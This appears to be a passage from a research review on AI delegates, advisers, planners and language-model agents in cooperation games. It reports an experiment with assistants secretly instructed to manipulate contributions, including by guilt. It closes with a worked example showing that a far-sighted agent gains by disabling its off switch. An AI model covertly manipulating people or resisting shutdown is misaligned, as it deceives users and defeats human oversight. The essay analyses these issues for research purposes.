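Terrucha and colleagues found that people who could reprogram their delegates after a failed first game tended to contribute more in the second. Groups that played directly with three options tended to give up after free-riders had made them fail. This suggests that commitment doesn't fully explain the delegates' cooperation. If delegates had cooperated only because their owners couldn't react, owners who had seen others free-ride should have made them more selfish for the second game. Being unable to react during the first game may have prevented a conflict that would have carried over into the next.

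Neither experiment separates the effect of reduced temptation from that of reduced retaliation. A third condition could use agents that their owners can overrule at any time. If groups in this condition cooperated as much as the others, planning itself would be responsible for the cooperation. If they cooperated less, a record of when owners overruled their agents would show whether they did so to take more for themselves or to punish somebody else. For a real fishery, the best delegate is probably one that can adjust its catch to the stock but can't increase it just because the price has gone up.

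### Advisers

An adviser leaves the decision with the person. Many experiments with AI advisers have found little or no effect on cooperation, and simple feedback about earnings also failed to stop melioration in the button experiments. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) suspected that AI advisers focus too much on giving information. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, they tested persuasion instead, with 1,283 participants in 307 games.

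Five people played each game. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and could contribute any number of them. If the group gave at least 30 in total, everyone kept their remaining tokens, which were worth 5 cents each. If it gave less, there was an 80 per cent chance that a flood would wipe out the round's earnings. The researchers lowered the target if somebody dropped out. Although this is a collective-risk game, each round started with new tokens and a new target, so it was a repeated game with fixed payoffs.

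Giving more is sometimes in a player's own interest. A player who gives nothing and causes the group to fail keeps 0.2 × 10 = 2 tokens on average. If the others fall short of 30 tokens by 8 or fewer, making up the difference leaves the player with at least 2. If the others have already reached 30, or if they give fewer than 20, any contribution is wasted. Players had to decide without knowing which case they were in.

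In the control group, people made one choice per round. The others made a first choice, then confirmed or changed it after receiving a message or talking to an AI assistant. One group received a fixed message in favour of high contributions. The rest talked for at least 30 seconds with an assistant that had secret instructions to push contributions either up or down. In half of the AI groups, the assistant adapted its arguments to the person's *social value orientation*, a measure of how somebody prefers to divide money with a stranger. For example, it could tell people who cared about others that the group was counting on them, and tell more individualistic people that contributing was insurance against their own loss.

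| Influence | Rounds in which the group met the target (of 5) | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI for cooperation, general | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| AI for cooperation, personalized | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI for selfishness, general | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| AI for selfishness, personalized | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

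In the first round, the personalized assistant raised contributions and success the most, followed by the general assistant and then the fixed message. The advantage over the control group faded after the first round or so, although people kept replying to the assistant. Over the whole game, personalized advice to cooperate did no better than general advice.

The effects of selfish advice were larger and lasted through all five rounds. The selfish assistant was told to play down the risk of a flood and make it seem rational to contribute less. Its personalized version told cooperative people that others would exploit their generosity. Groups with this version met the target in 41 per cent of rounds, compared with 75 per cent in the control group.

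The advice was bad even for people who cared only about money. Groups with the personalized selfish assistant earned $0.49, no more than the $0.50 (five rounds of 2 tokens) that each player could expect if nobody ever contributed. Groups that gave exactly 6 tokens each would have earned $1.00.

Møller and colleagues conclude that antisocial persuasion is more persistent than prosocial persuasion. Their data support this for the two assistants they built, but the assistants differed in the size of their suggestions as well as in their aims. The selfish assistant usually suggested giving 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative one usually suggested giving 1 more. Equal rises and falls in giving would also have different effects on meeting the target. The control group gave 6.30 tokens on average and needed 6 to reach the target, so a fall of 0.9 brought the average below it, while an equal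 rise would mostly have added a surplus. A fairer comparison would have both assistants recommend changes of the same size, in a game where groups start well below the target.

Having time to reconsider probably does not explain why the groups with cooperative assistants did better. People who saw the fixed message also chose twice, and their groups met the target no more often than the control group. People who had longer conversations changed their contributions more, but they may have talked longer because they were already open to persuasion.

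### Planners that change rules and contacts

A planner changes the situation people face instead of telling them what to do. Mu and colleagues mention that one way AI could promote cooperation among people is by recommending whom to interact with. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, Kevin McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this in groups of 16 people connected in a network. A player who cooperates pays a cost so that each neighbour receives a benefit. The payoffs per link stay the same, but the network is a state that carries over from one round to the next.

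The researchers trained a planner in simulation to recommend that players make or break particular links. Groups with the planner ended the game with an average cooperation rate of 77.7 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose network never changed. The planner moved defectors into small neighbourhoods of highly cooperative players instead of isolating them, and the defectors tended to become more cooperative there.

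In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Raphael Koster and colleagues (2025) used a game that is closer to the problem of the lake because it has a changing state that people can damage. A planner repeatedly hands out resources from a common pool, and each player can keep what they receive or return some of it, which then grows. If players return too little, the pool shrinks and the planner has less to hand out later.

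The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained the planner on these simulated players to maximize their total return. The planner learned to be more generous when the pool was fuller and to temporarily give defectors less. With human players, it produced a larger and more equal surplus than simpler rules for dividing the pool. The researchers also studied what it had learned and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players liked this rule better.

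### Which effects lasted

Changing people's situation seemed to have a longer-lasting effect than trying to persuade them. McKee and colleagues' groups were still cooperating at a high rate when the game ended, while the benefit of Møller and colleagues' cooperative assistants had faded. But nobody has compared the two approaches in the same game. The planners and the assistants also both stayed active until the end, so the experiments don't show whether people would have gone on cooperating without the planners. The assistants' benefit faded even though they were still trying to persuade people, which is a worse sign for advisers than a decline after the advice had stopped.

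Talk has lasting effects when later events confirm it. Anwar and Georgalos found that one conversation supported cooperation throughout a game, and the partner who had talked about cooperating then did so. An adviser who doesn't play can't keep such a promise. The effect of selfish advice may have lasted for a similar reason. When an assistant tells each member of a group that the others won't contribute, and they all contribute less, the next total seems to confirm the warning.

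Advice to cooperate can lead players to give less later in such a game. If everybody gives more and the group's total passes 30, each player can see that somebody gave too much and has a reason to cut back. The round-by-round decline might then reflect sensible adjustment more than a loss of goodwill.

A lasting resource could change these results in either direction. If advice prevents overfishing for just one season, the larger stock may still benefit the crews for years. A season of selfish advice could ruin the stock before anyone noticed the advice was bad. To test this, researchers would need to add an adviser to a game like Koster and colleagues' and stop the advice halfway through.

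### The objection that nudging is manipulation

An assistant that improves a group's results may still treat its members badly. Møller and colleagues told their cooperative assistant to influence people "subtly", and its instructions for influencing cooperative people included "subtle guilt about disappointing the team". Guilt can lead someone to give more whether or not that would help the group in that round. A person who knew about these instructions would have reason to feel manipulated.

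One reply is that the system should disclose what it is and what it is trying to do. Disclosure needn't make it less useful, since Anwar and Georgalos's participants knew that they were talking to an AI and still cooperated at high rates. But their AI was a partner, and people who know that an adviser is an AI may still not know which way it has been instructed to push them. Disclosure is also a weak protection if the pressure works on people who know about it. A stricter rule would limit the adviser to reasons that are true and relevant. It could then say "Your contribution may protect your own earnings", but not "the others won't sacrifice like you" unless it had evidence for that.

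Consent is easiest to get with delegates, because people choose or program them and can see what they have chosen. It is harder with advisers and planners, because they affect people who never agreed to their use. If one crew accepts selfish advice, the other crews on the lake lose fish too. For a planner, the crews might vote on the rule and keep the power to repeal it, but this is only meaningful if they understand the rule. That is a strong argument for Koster and colleagues' simpler version, even if a more complicated one earned slightly more.

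Disclosure and consent don't settle who should choose the assistant's goal. Møller and colleagues reversed their assistant's effect by rewriting its instructions, so whoever controls the instructions can choose the direction of the effect. More cooperation isn't always better for everyone. Companies that cooperate to keep prices high, for example, solve a social dilemma among themselves at their customers' expense. People outside the group therefore need some say in the goal, and independent checks are especially important if the system's reward depends on changing how people behave.

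The law covers only part of this. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or somebody else. A separate ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

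Article 5 would probably not ban an assistant that uses guilt to raise contributions to a flood defence, because significant harm would be hard to show. The selfish assistant did no significant harm either, since it cost its users only about 19 cents each. But the same methods could be banned if they led a town to neglect a real flood defence, because harm to other people counts. Adapting arguments to somebody's social value orientation does not in itself exploit a listed weakness. Article 5 therefore leaves a good deal of subtle pressure legal, and stricter limits would have to come from the people who run such systems or from other rules.

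## Tests of language-model agents

Many of the newest AI partners and advisers are language models. Researchers usually test how cooperative these models are with matrix games, which are easy to run and score. Most of the evidence suggests that a model's cooperation in matrix games predicts little about how it will act in a sequential game, such as one where players fish a lake whose stock can collapse. This evidence is indirect, because none of the studies below gave the same models the same instructions in both kinds of game.

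### One choice, and ways to change the incentives

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four matrix games against one another and told each to maximize its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Two of the games were a Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the fourth, the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. Each combination of models, game and rules ran three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

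When the models chose only once, all the recent ones defected, usually every time. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less than others, but here the models without such reasoning defected too. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time, though it contributed nothing in about 80 per cent of public-goods games.

The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation pay:

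- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- *Reputation*: players change partners every round and see what the new partner did recently. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- *Mediation*: players can hand their decision to a third party, whose plan they all know in advance.
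- *Contracts*: players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which a population of users gradually switches to whichever model earns more.

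| Rule | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One choice, no added rule | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, simple | 32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller | 23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each kind of rule can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the theory doesn't explain why reputation did so much worse than contracts. The models seem to have had trouble using information about strangers. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record yet.

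In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated about equally often whether the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90 per cent. Cooperation was an equilibrium at all three values, because with this game's payoffs (R = 2, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), grim trigger sustains it whenever the discount factor is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. The result therefore doesn't show that the models failed to think about the future. A better test would include a chance below 50 per cent, where a model that weighs the future correctly should stop cooperating.

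Contracts may also be harder to use successfully in a sequential dilemma. In a matrix game, a contract can attach a payment to the action labeled "defect", but two fishing crews sharing a lake would first have to agree on how large a catch counts as overfishing and find a way to measure it.

### Longer memories

Repetition helps cooperation only if players can remember something, but more memory isn't always better. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied seven open models, each playing against copies of itself in the same four kinds of game. After every round the game had a 99 per cent chance of continuing, up to a limit of 500 rounds. The researchers told the models to aim for the highest long-term total. They varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80, and ran every setting three times.

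With no history, the models mostly defected. They typically cooperated most when they could see one to five past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew, and in the other ten it stayed at 95 per cent or higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80.

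A long history might reduce cooperation because models handle long prompts badly or because a longer history contains more old defections. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues kept the history in the Trust Game at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. All five models in this test cooperated much more than with the real history, so the old defections mattered more than the length. Reasoning often made the problem worse. Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the Trust Game when it gave only its decision, but only 7 per cent of the time when it had to reason first. According to the researchers, the written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

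The same experiment shows how little one matrix game says about another. These are the cooperation rates with 80 visible rounds:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public-goods game | Traveler's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 53% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 4% | 13% |
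| Mistral-7B | 85% | 50% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21% | 5% | 3% |

Five of the seven models cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet their cooperation rates in the public-goods game ranged from 4 to 100 per cent. The instructions, the partners and the chance of another round were the same in both games. If full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't predict behaviour in another game with a fixed payoff table, it is unlikely to predict behaviour in a game where the environment also changes.

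### Teaching models to look ahead

The written reasoning of some models shows a simple form of myopia. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. In one example, Qwen3-8B assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p, and calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. It defected because the second amount is always larger. The calculation is correct for a single round, but the game had 30 rounds, and the calculation left out how defecting would affect the partner's later choices.

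The researchers therefore added one sentence to the instructions, reminding the models that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. They report results for two models, each of which played 50 games against each of four simple programs, two "generous" and two "extortionate". A generous program tends to keep cooperating with a cooperator, while an extortionate one defects often enough to earn more than its partner. With the reminder, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous programs and with extortionate ones rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. A second measure, how far the model's cooperation drops after the partner exploits it, hardly changed (93 points without the reminder and 91 with it). Llama-3.1-8B showed no improvement on either measure.

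Jung and colleagues conclude that the reminder activated an ability that reasoning models already had. The larger gap is a doubtful sign of foresight, however, because cooperating was the profitable response to both kinds of program. The stronger extortionate program cooperates with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation, 0.538 after exploiting a cooperator, and never after its partner defects. Against a partner who always cooperates, it therefore cooperates in a share x of rounds, where

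$$x = 0.692x + 0.538(1-x), \quad\text{so}\quad x \approx 0.64$$

The partner then earns about 3 × 0.64 = 1.9 points per round, while a partner who always defects earns only 1. Against the stronger generous program, the first strategy earns 3 and always defecting earns about 2.2. A model that maximized its own total, as instructed, would have cooperated with both programs for most of the game and shown almost no gap.

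The reminder helped Qwen3-8B keep cooperating with generous programs, which raised its earnings. But the model kept refusing to cooperate with extortionate programs, which lowered its earnings. Refusing might make sense against an opponent who could learn from it, as a person might, but these programs never changed their strategies.

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to reason about the future. They collected written reasoning from the public-goods game, kept the examples that focused on long-term consequences, and fine-tuned the model on them. When the model could see the previous 80 rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent in the public-goods game, from 85 to 100 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 35 to 100 per cent in the Trust Game, and from 17 to 96 per cent in the Traveler's Dilemma. At some other history lengths, however, between an eighth and a quarter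 of the Traveler's Dilemma runs still broke down into undercutting.

The training examples came from only one of the four games, so the model didn't just memorize which option to pick. It may still have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead, because 98 per cent of the chosen examples ended in cooperation. Games between copies of one model can't distinguish these explanations. Playing against a partner who always defects would help, because a model that looks ahead would stop cooperating, while one that had only learned to cooperate would continue. The researchers present the training as a way to investigate the cause of the decline, and don't claim it is a solution.

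### Slower replies

Real agents don't always learn immediately what their partners have done. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) let pairs of agents switch between cooperating and defecting at any second of a one-minute Prisoner's Dilemma. Each switch took effect, and became visible to the partner, only after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The researchers used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, ran ten games for each delay, and measured behaviour over the last 20 seconds of each game.

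The agents cooperated most when there was no delay. Mutual cooperation fell when the delay was 5 or 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds. One-sided defection followed the opposite pattern, and mutual defection hardly changed.

A delay makes defection more tempting because the partner retaliates later. Exploiting a cooperator earns 5 points per second and mutual cooperation earns 3, so a defector gains 2 extra points for every second before the retaliation takes effect, or at least 10 points with a 5-second delay and 40 with a 20-second delay. One agent took its partner's slow response as a sign of patience and defected again.

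Cooperation recovered at longer delays even though the temptation was greater. Nishimoto and colleagues think slow replies break up the chains of defection and retaliation. They reproduced the pattern with a simple program that usually played tit-for-tat and, when it didn't, was more likely to defect the longer the delay. The length of the game may also explain much of the recovery. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect after 20 seconds and the reply after 40, so a one-minute game is too short for a long exchange. Longer games would show whether cooperation really recovers.

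The agents also had assigned personalities, with high agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, so the results may not hold for the same models without those personalities. The one-stage payoff table was the same at every delay, so the experiment tests timing rather than a changing environment. It still shows that such a table can't predict cooperation by itself.

### A shared stock that can run out

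The best-known early test with a changing resource is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource over many rounds and talk between harvests. Most groups failed to keep cooperating. They did better when the prompt included what would happen if everyone acted the same way, for example that the lake would be empty if everyone fished more than a certain amount. In later variations on this setting, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents punish one another, and Steffen Backmann and colleagues gave them moral instructions that conflicted with their payoffs.

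In these games, agents know how their payoffs depend on what they do. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, removed that knowledge. Their agents choose how much effort to put into fishing, see what they catch and must eat a fixed amount each round. They can punish others at a cost to themselves, see how some of the others are doing, and vote on a rule for the group. After each harvest, a remaining stock R grows by

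$$rR\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right)$$

where K is the largest stock the lake can hold. Growth is greatest at R = K/2, so the group can take at most rK/4 per round without running the stock down. That is 5 per cent of K in the harsh environment (r = 0.2) and 15 per cent in the rich one (r = 0.6).

The researchers tested seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each condition. The agents started with selfish beliefs, altruistic beliefs or a mixture. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved. In the harsh environment, groups of larger models, such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while smaller models failed early whatever their starting beliefs. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds, and their rules for the group stayed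 cautious.

Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved in the rich environment because they caught too little. This can't happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a group always does best if everyone chooses "cooperate". On the lake, restraint helps only if the agents also work out how much to take. Survival time therefore depends on both restraint and skill, and a short run could mean that agents were too greedy or too careful.

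Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models with parts of the design removed. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others' results lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from others lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Copying whoever had the biggest catch helped little, perhaps because overfishing brings the biggest catch in the short run.

### Rules that the agents had to discover

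*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on harder variants of Cleanup and Harvest, with hidden rules that change from one episode to the next. In the Cleanup variant, agents pick up two tools in a row, and only seven of the 16 possible pairs affect the waste. In the Harvest variant, apples of different colours and ripeness have different values and grow back at different speeds. Each game has more than 50 million possible sets of rules. An episode consists of five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules, and agents carry their own notes from one trial to the next.

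The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in teams of five copies. Each team played three episodes of each game. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. Almost every model did better in the second trial of the cleaning game than in the first, but for several the improvement didn't last.

To see how evenly a team shared the cleaning, the researchers calculated an effective number of cleaners:

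$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent i's share of the work. If all five clean equally, the result is 5. If one does 60 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, it is 2.5. The number fell over the five trials for nearly every model. This needn't mean that agents were free-riding, since a team can gain from having specialists. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both their total cleaning and their earnings high. But four other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less, and some agents wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others.

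In the orchard game, most teams stripped the orchard early and earned little more than a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can. No team had apples left at the end of a trial, but requiring that would be a little too strict, because the orchard is restored before the next trial and eating the last apples just before the end does no harm. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out that it should wait for apples to grow back and made the orchard last much longer. It did this best in the second trial. From the third trial on, most of its agents concluded that holding back rarely helped them because others took the apples.

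Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while two other models almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the orchard game, Claude stopped limiting its harvest, and the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as single-model teams of the weaker models had.

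The contrast fits the structure of the two games. One agent can clean enough for everybody, but if one agent leaves apples on the tree, the other four can take them. Both games are sequential dilemmas, yet a single test of "cooperativeness" would not have shown this difference. Each team played only three episodes of each game, so the ranking of the models is less certain than this broad pattern.

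### Programs that control every player

Language models can cooperate very well in sequential dilemmas if one of them plans for everybody. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), one model writes a program that controls all ten players in Cleanup or all four in Gathering. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly improves the first model's instructions, feedback and tools. Gallego did eight runs in Cleanup and four in Gathering, with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the program.

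These are the average results for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cleanup:

| What the second model tried to maximize | Group reward per step | Equality | Total reward of the worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original instructions) | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Group reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Reward of the worst-off player | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

When the goal was to maximize the group's reward, the programs made some players clean all the time. When the goal was to maximize the reward of the worst-off player, they had players take turns or had everyone switch together between cleaning and eating. The second goal lowered the group's reward by only about 1 per cent with Gemini, but from 3.12 to 2.57 with Sonnet. In Gathering, where no one has to do unrewarded work, maximizing the group's reward produced near-equal individual rewards without any special rule.

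Gallego cautions that these results come from joint optimization and aren't an equilibrium among self-interested players. A player that loses 211 points so that others can eat would leave the arrangement if it could. Even if players shared the cleaning fairly, one might gain by skipping its turn. The programs also see the whole map, unlike the agents in most sequential dilemmas. The experiment therefore shows that language models can find a good plan for Cleanup, as a central manager might, but it doesn't show that separate agents would follow the plan.

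### From one kind of game to the other

Three models appear in both a matrix-game study and the commons study by Gupta and colleagues. GPT-4o was the only model in *CoopEval* that often cooperated in a single round, and its groups fished cautiously in the commons. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly in three of the four repeated games in *The Memory Curse*, but its groups were the only ones that lasted a significantly shorter time than GPT-4o's in the harsh commons. Claude Sonnet 4, which played the game with delays, also fished cautiously in the commons. These comparisons are weak because the prompts, partners and numbers of players differed, and three models are too few to show a correlation.

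In *The Memory Curse*, a long record of past defections made models less cooperative, and in the orchard game Claude Opus 5.5 became less restrained as its notes filled with examples of others taking the apples. This similarity between the two kinds of game may be superficial. In a repeated matrix game, patient players can restore cooperation by forgiving an old defection, with little loss. In the orchard, the agents were largely right that others would take whatever they left, and there might have been nothing left to share by the time trust had recovered.

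Vespa and Wilson's experiments with people kept the payoffs the same and changed only whether the state stayed fixed, moved by chance or responded to the players' choices. For a direct test, researchers could give language models those three versions with identical instructions and check whether the models that cooperate most in the fixed version also cooperate most when defection can damage the state. The test would need a wide range of models, since rankings of only a few could match by chance.

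### Famous games in the training data

The Prisoner's Dilemma almost certainly appears many times in language models' training data, so the models may repeat what was written about it rather than reason about the game they are given. Gupta and colleagues raise this objection to all tests in which actions lead directly to known rewards. Tewolde and colleagues likewise suspect that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is simple or because it is common in the training data. Either explanation could account equally well for the high scores for that game in *The Memory Curse*.

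Recalling textbook advice could make a model cooperate less or more, because textbooks recommend defecting if the game is played once and often recommend tit-for-tat if it is repeated. Recent models come close to this pattern, defecting in single rounds and cooperating much more in repeated ones. They might be reasoning soundly, recalling the advice or both, and researchers can't tell which from a test with the standard payoffs.

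Sequential games reduce the problem but don't remove it. A model can't have memorized which of 50 million sets of rules applies in a particular orchard, so it has to discover the rules. But its training data may well include descriptions of Cleanup and Harvest, and the story of the overfished lake is as famous as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, some agents started with the belief that they should preserve the lake for future generations, which comes close to telling them not to overfish.

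A better test would use games in which the well-known answer is wrong. For example, researchers could describe a game in the usual words of the Prisoner's Dilemma but change one payoff so that a player no longer gains by defecting, or describe a lake where the fish are fully replenished every year no matter how many are caught. A model that reasons from the rules would change its behaviour, while one that relies on the familiar story would still defect in the first game and limit its catch in the second.

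### Cooperation without strategic skill

A model may also cooperate because it fails to notice that defecting would earn more. This probably explains some of GPT-4o's choices in single rounds. Tewolde and colleagues saw cases where it recognized that one action was always better but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In *SODE*, Llama-3.1-8B tended to keep cooperating, or even cooperate more, after its partner had exploited it, which Jung and colleagues call passive compliance. This happened to earn points against the extortionate programs, but the model cooperated less with generous programs, where cooperating earned even more, so it doesn't seem to have been following a plan.

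The results with mediators suggest that not all cooperation comes from such mistakes, because the better models gained more from cooperation. GPT-4o got only 24 per cent of the possible gain, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash got between 76 and 87 per cent. These four had defected in almost every single-round game, but they cooperated once the rules made it worthwhile. When they gave written reasoning, it mostly appealed to their own interest.

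Defection can also be a mistake, as in Qwen3-8B's one-round calculation and in the Stag Hunt, where GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the better equilibrium. Greater skill should therefore reduce cooperation where defecting has the higher payoff and increase it where cooperating does, much as larger networks had opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack.

It is unclear how much of the failure in the orchard game comes from a lack of skill and how much from incentives. Claude Opus 5.5 understood that apples need time to grow back, so ignorance can't fully explain why its teams ran out of them. The weaker models may never have understood this. Researchers could separate the two causes by rewarding every agent for the whole team's harvest, much as Yasir and colleagues did when they trained one policy to maximize both hunters' combined reward.

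## Design arguments: how far ahead an AI agent should look

Agents that know how apples grow back can still strip an orchard if they give later harvests little weight. An obvious remedy is to make AI agents look further ahead, but some safety researchers recommend training very capable systems to look only a step or so ahead.

### Three kinds of machine myopia

An AI agent can be short-sighted in at least three ways:

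- *A low discount factor.* The agent can predict later rewards but gives them little weight. It would overfish a lake even with a perfect forecast of the collapse.
- *Shallow planning.* The agent searches only a few steps ahead before it acts. If the stock will collapse in ten steps and the agent looks five steps ahead, the collapse never enters its calculation.
- *A short-sighted training objective.* Training scores each action by itself, so later events have no effect on what the agent learns. Developers do this when they train a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, use the term "alignment myopia" for this focus on immediate preferences.

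Training on the next reward alone is mathematically the same as using a discount factor of 0, but the resulting system may still behave as if it planned. For example, language models learn to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. We therefore can't determine how far-sighted a system's behaviour will be from its training objective alone.

### What a discount factor implies

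Designers usually choose discount factors between about 0.95 and 0.995, according to *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024). Small differences in this range matter a lot. The last column below shows how much an agent would give up now to avoid a loss of 1 point per step that starts 1,000 steps from now and continues forever.

| Discount factor | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps | Value now of avoiding the permanent loss |
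|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 0.004 |
| 0.995 | 61% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 368 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent would accept permanent ruin a thousand steps away for an extra 0.005 points today. A thousand steps is almost three years if the agent acts once a day, but about 17 minutes if it acts once a second. To value next year at 95 per cent of this year, an agent that acts daily needs a discount factor of about 0.99986.

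Designers don't simply choose such a high value because it makes learning noisier. Each later reward that an agent learns from brings some randomness of its own. Suppose the rewards vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the discounted total is then

$$1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is about 50 for a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 for 0.999. The agent therefore needs about ten times as many trials at 0.999 to detect the same small difference between two actions. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends discounting for this reason, as discounting effectively shortens the sum.

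The learning method can make the problem worse. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) reports that, with common settings, the squared error of ordinary Q-learning can shrink as slowly as $1/n^{2(1-\gamma)}$ after $n$ updates. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a thousand times more experience would reduce the squared error by only about 13 per cent. The paper attributes this to the need to estimate a very large number. If the average reward is 1 per step, the value of every action is close to 100, but the choice between actions depends on small differences between these values. A version of Q-learning that uses relative values avoids this slowdown.

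A low discount factor can help when data is scarce, but according to *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021), the best policy under one may be very poor when judged over the long run.

### The case for a long horizon

An agent that gives no weight to later rewards has no reason to leave any fish in a lake, unless its objective separately rewards restraint. Making the agent care about other people doesn't always solve this. An agent that valued everybody's present rewards equally but ignored the future would still pick the last apple in a patch, because nobody loses anything at that moment.

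Denton and colleagues make a similar argument about AI assistants. A student may prefer a chatbot that completes an assignment, and rate it highly, but learn less as a result. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the specialists more productive at first, while their expertise gradually eroded. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training on immediate ratings isn't the only cause of such harms. But if a harm appears only after months, ratings of single replies can't teach a model to avoid it.

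Longer horizons can also remove some bad incentives. Clickbait gets attention today but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that also counts later clicks may not. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

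### Seeking advantage over others

A longer horizon also gives an agent more to gain from getting an advantage now and using it later, as the patient agents in Gathering did when they shot their rivals. The same reasoning applies to an agent that its owners can switch off.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and faces a 10 per cent chance of permanent shutdown at the next step. It can remove that risk by disabling the off switch, but it loses 5 points by doing so. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future after this step is worth 9 points, so removing the risk is worth only 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future is worth 99 points and removing the risk is worth 9.9, so only the agent that gives more weight to future points gains by disabling the switch.

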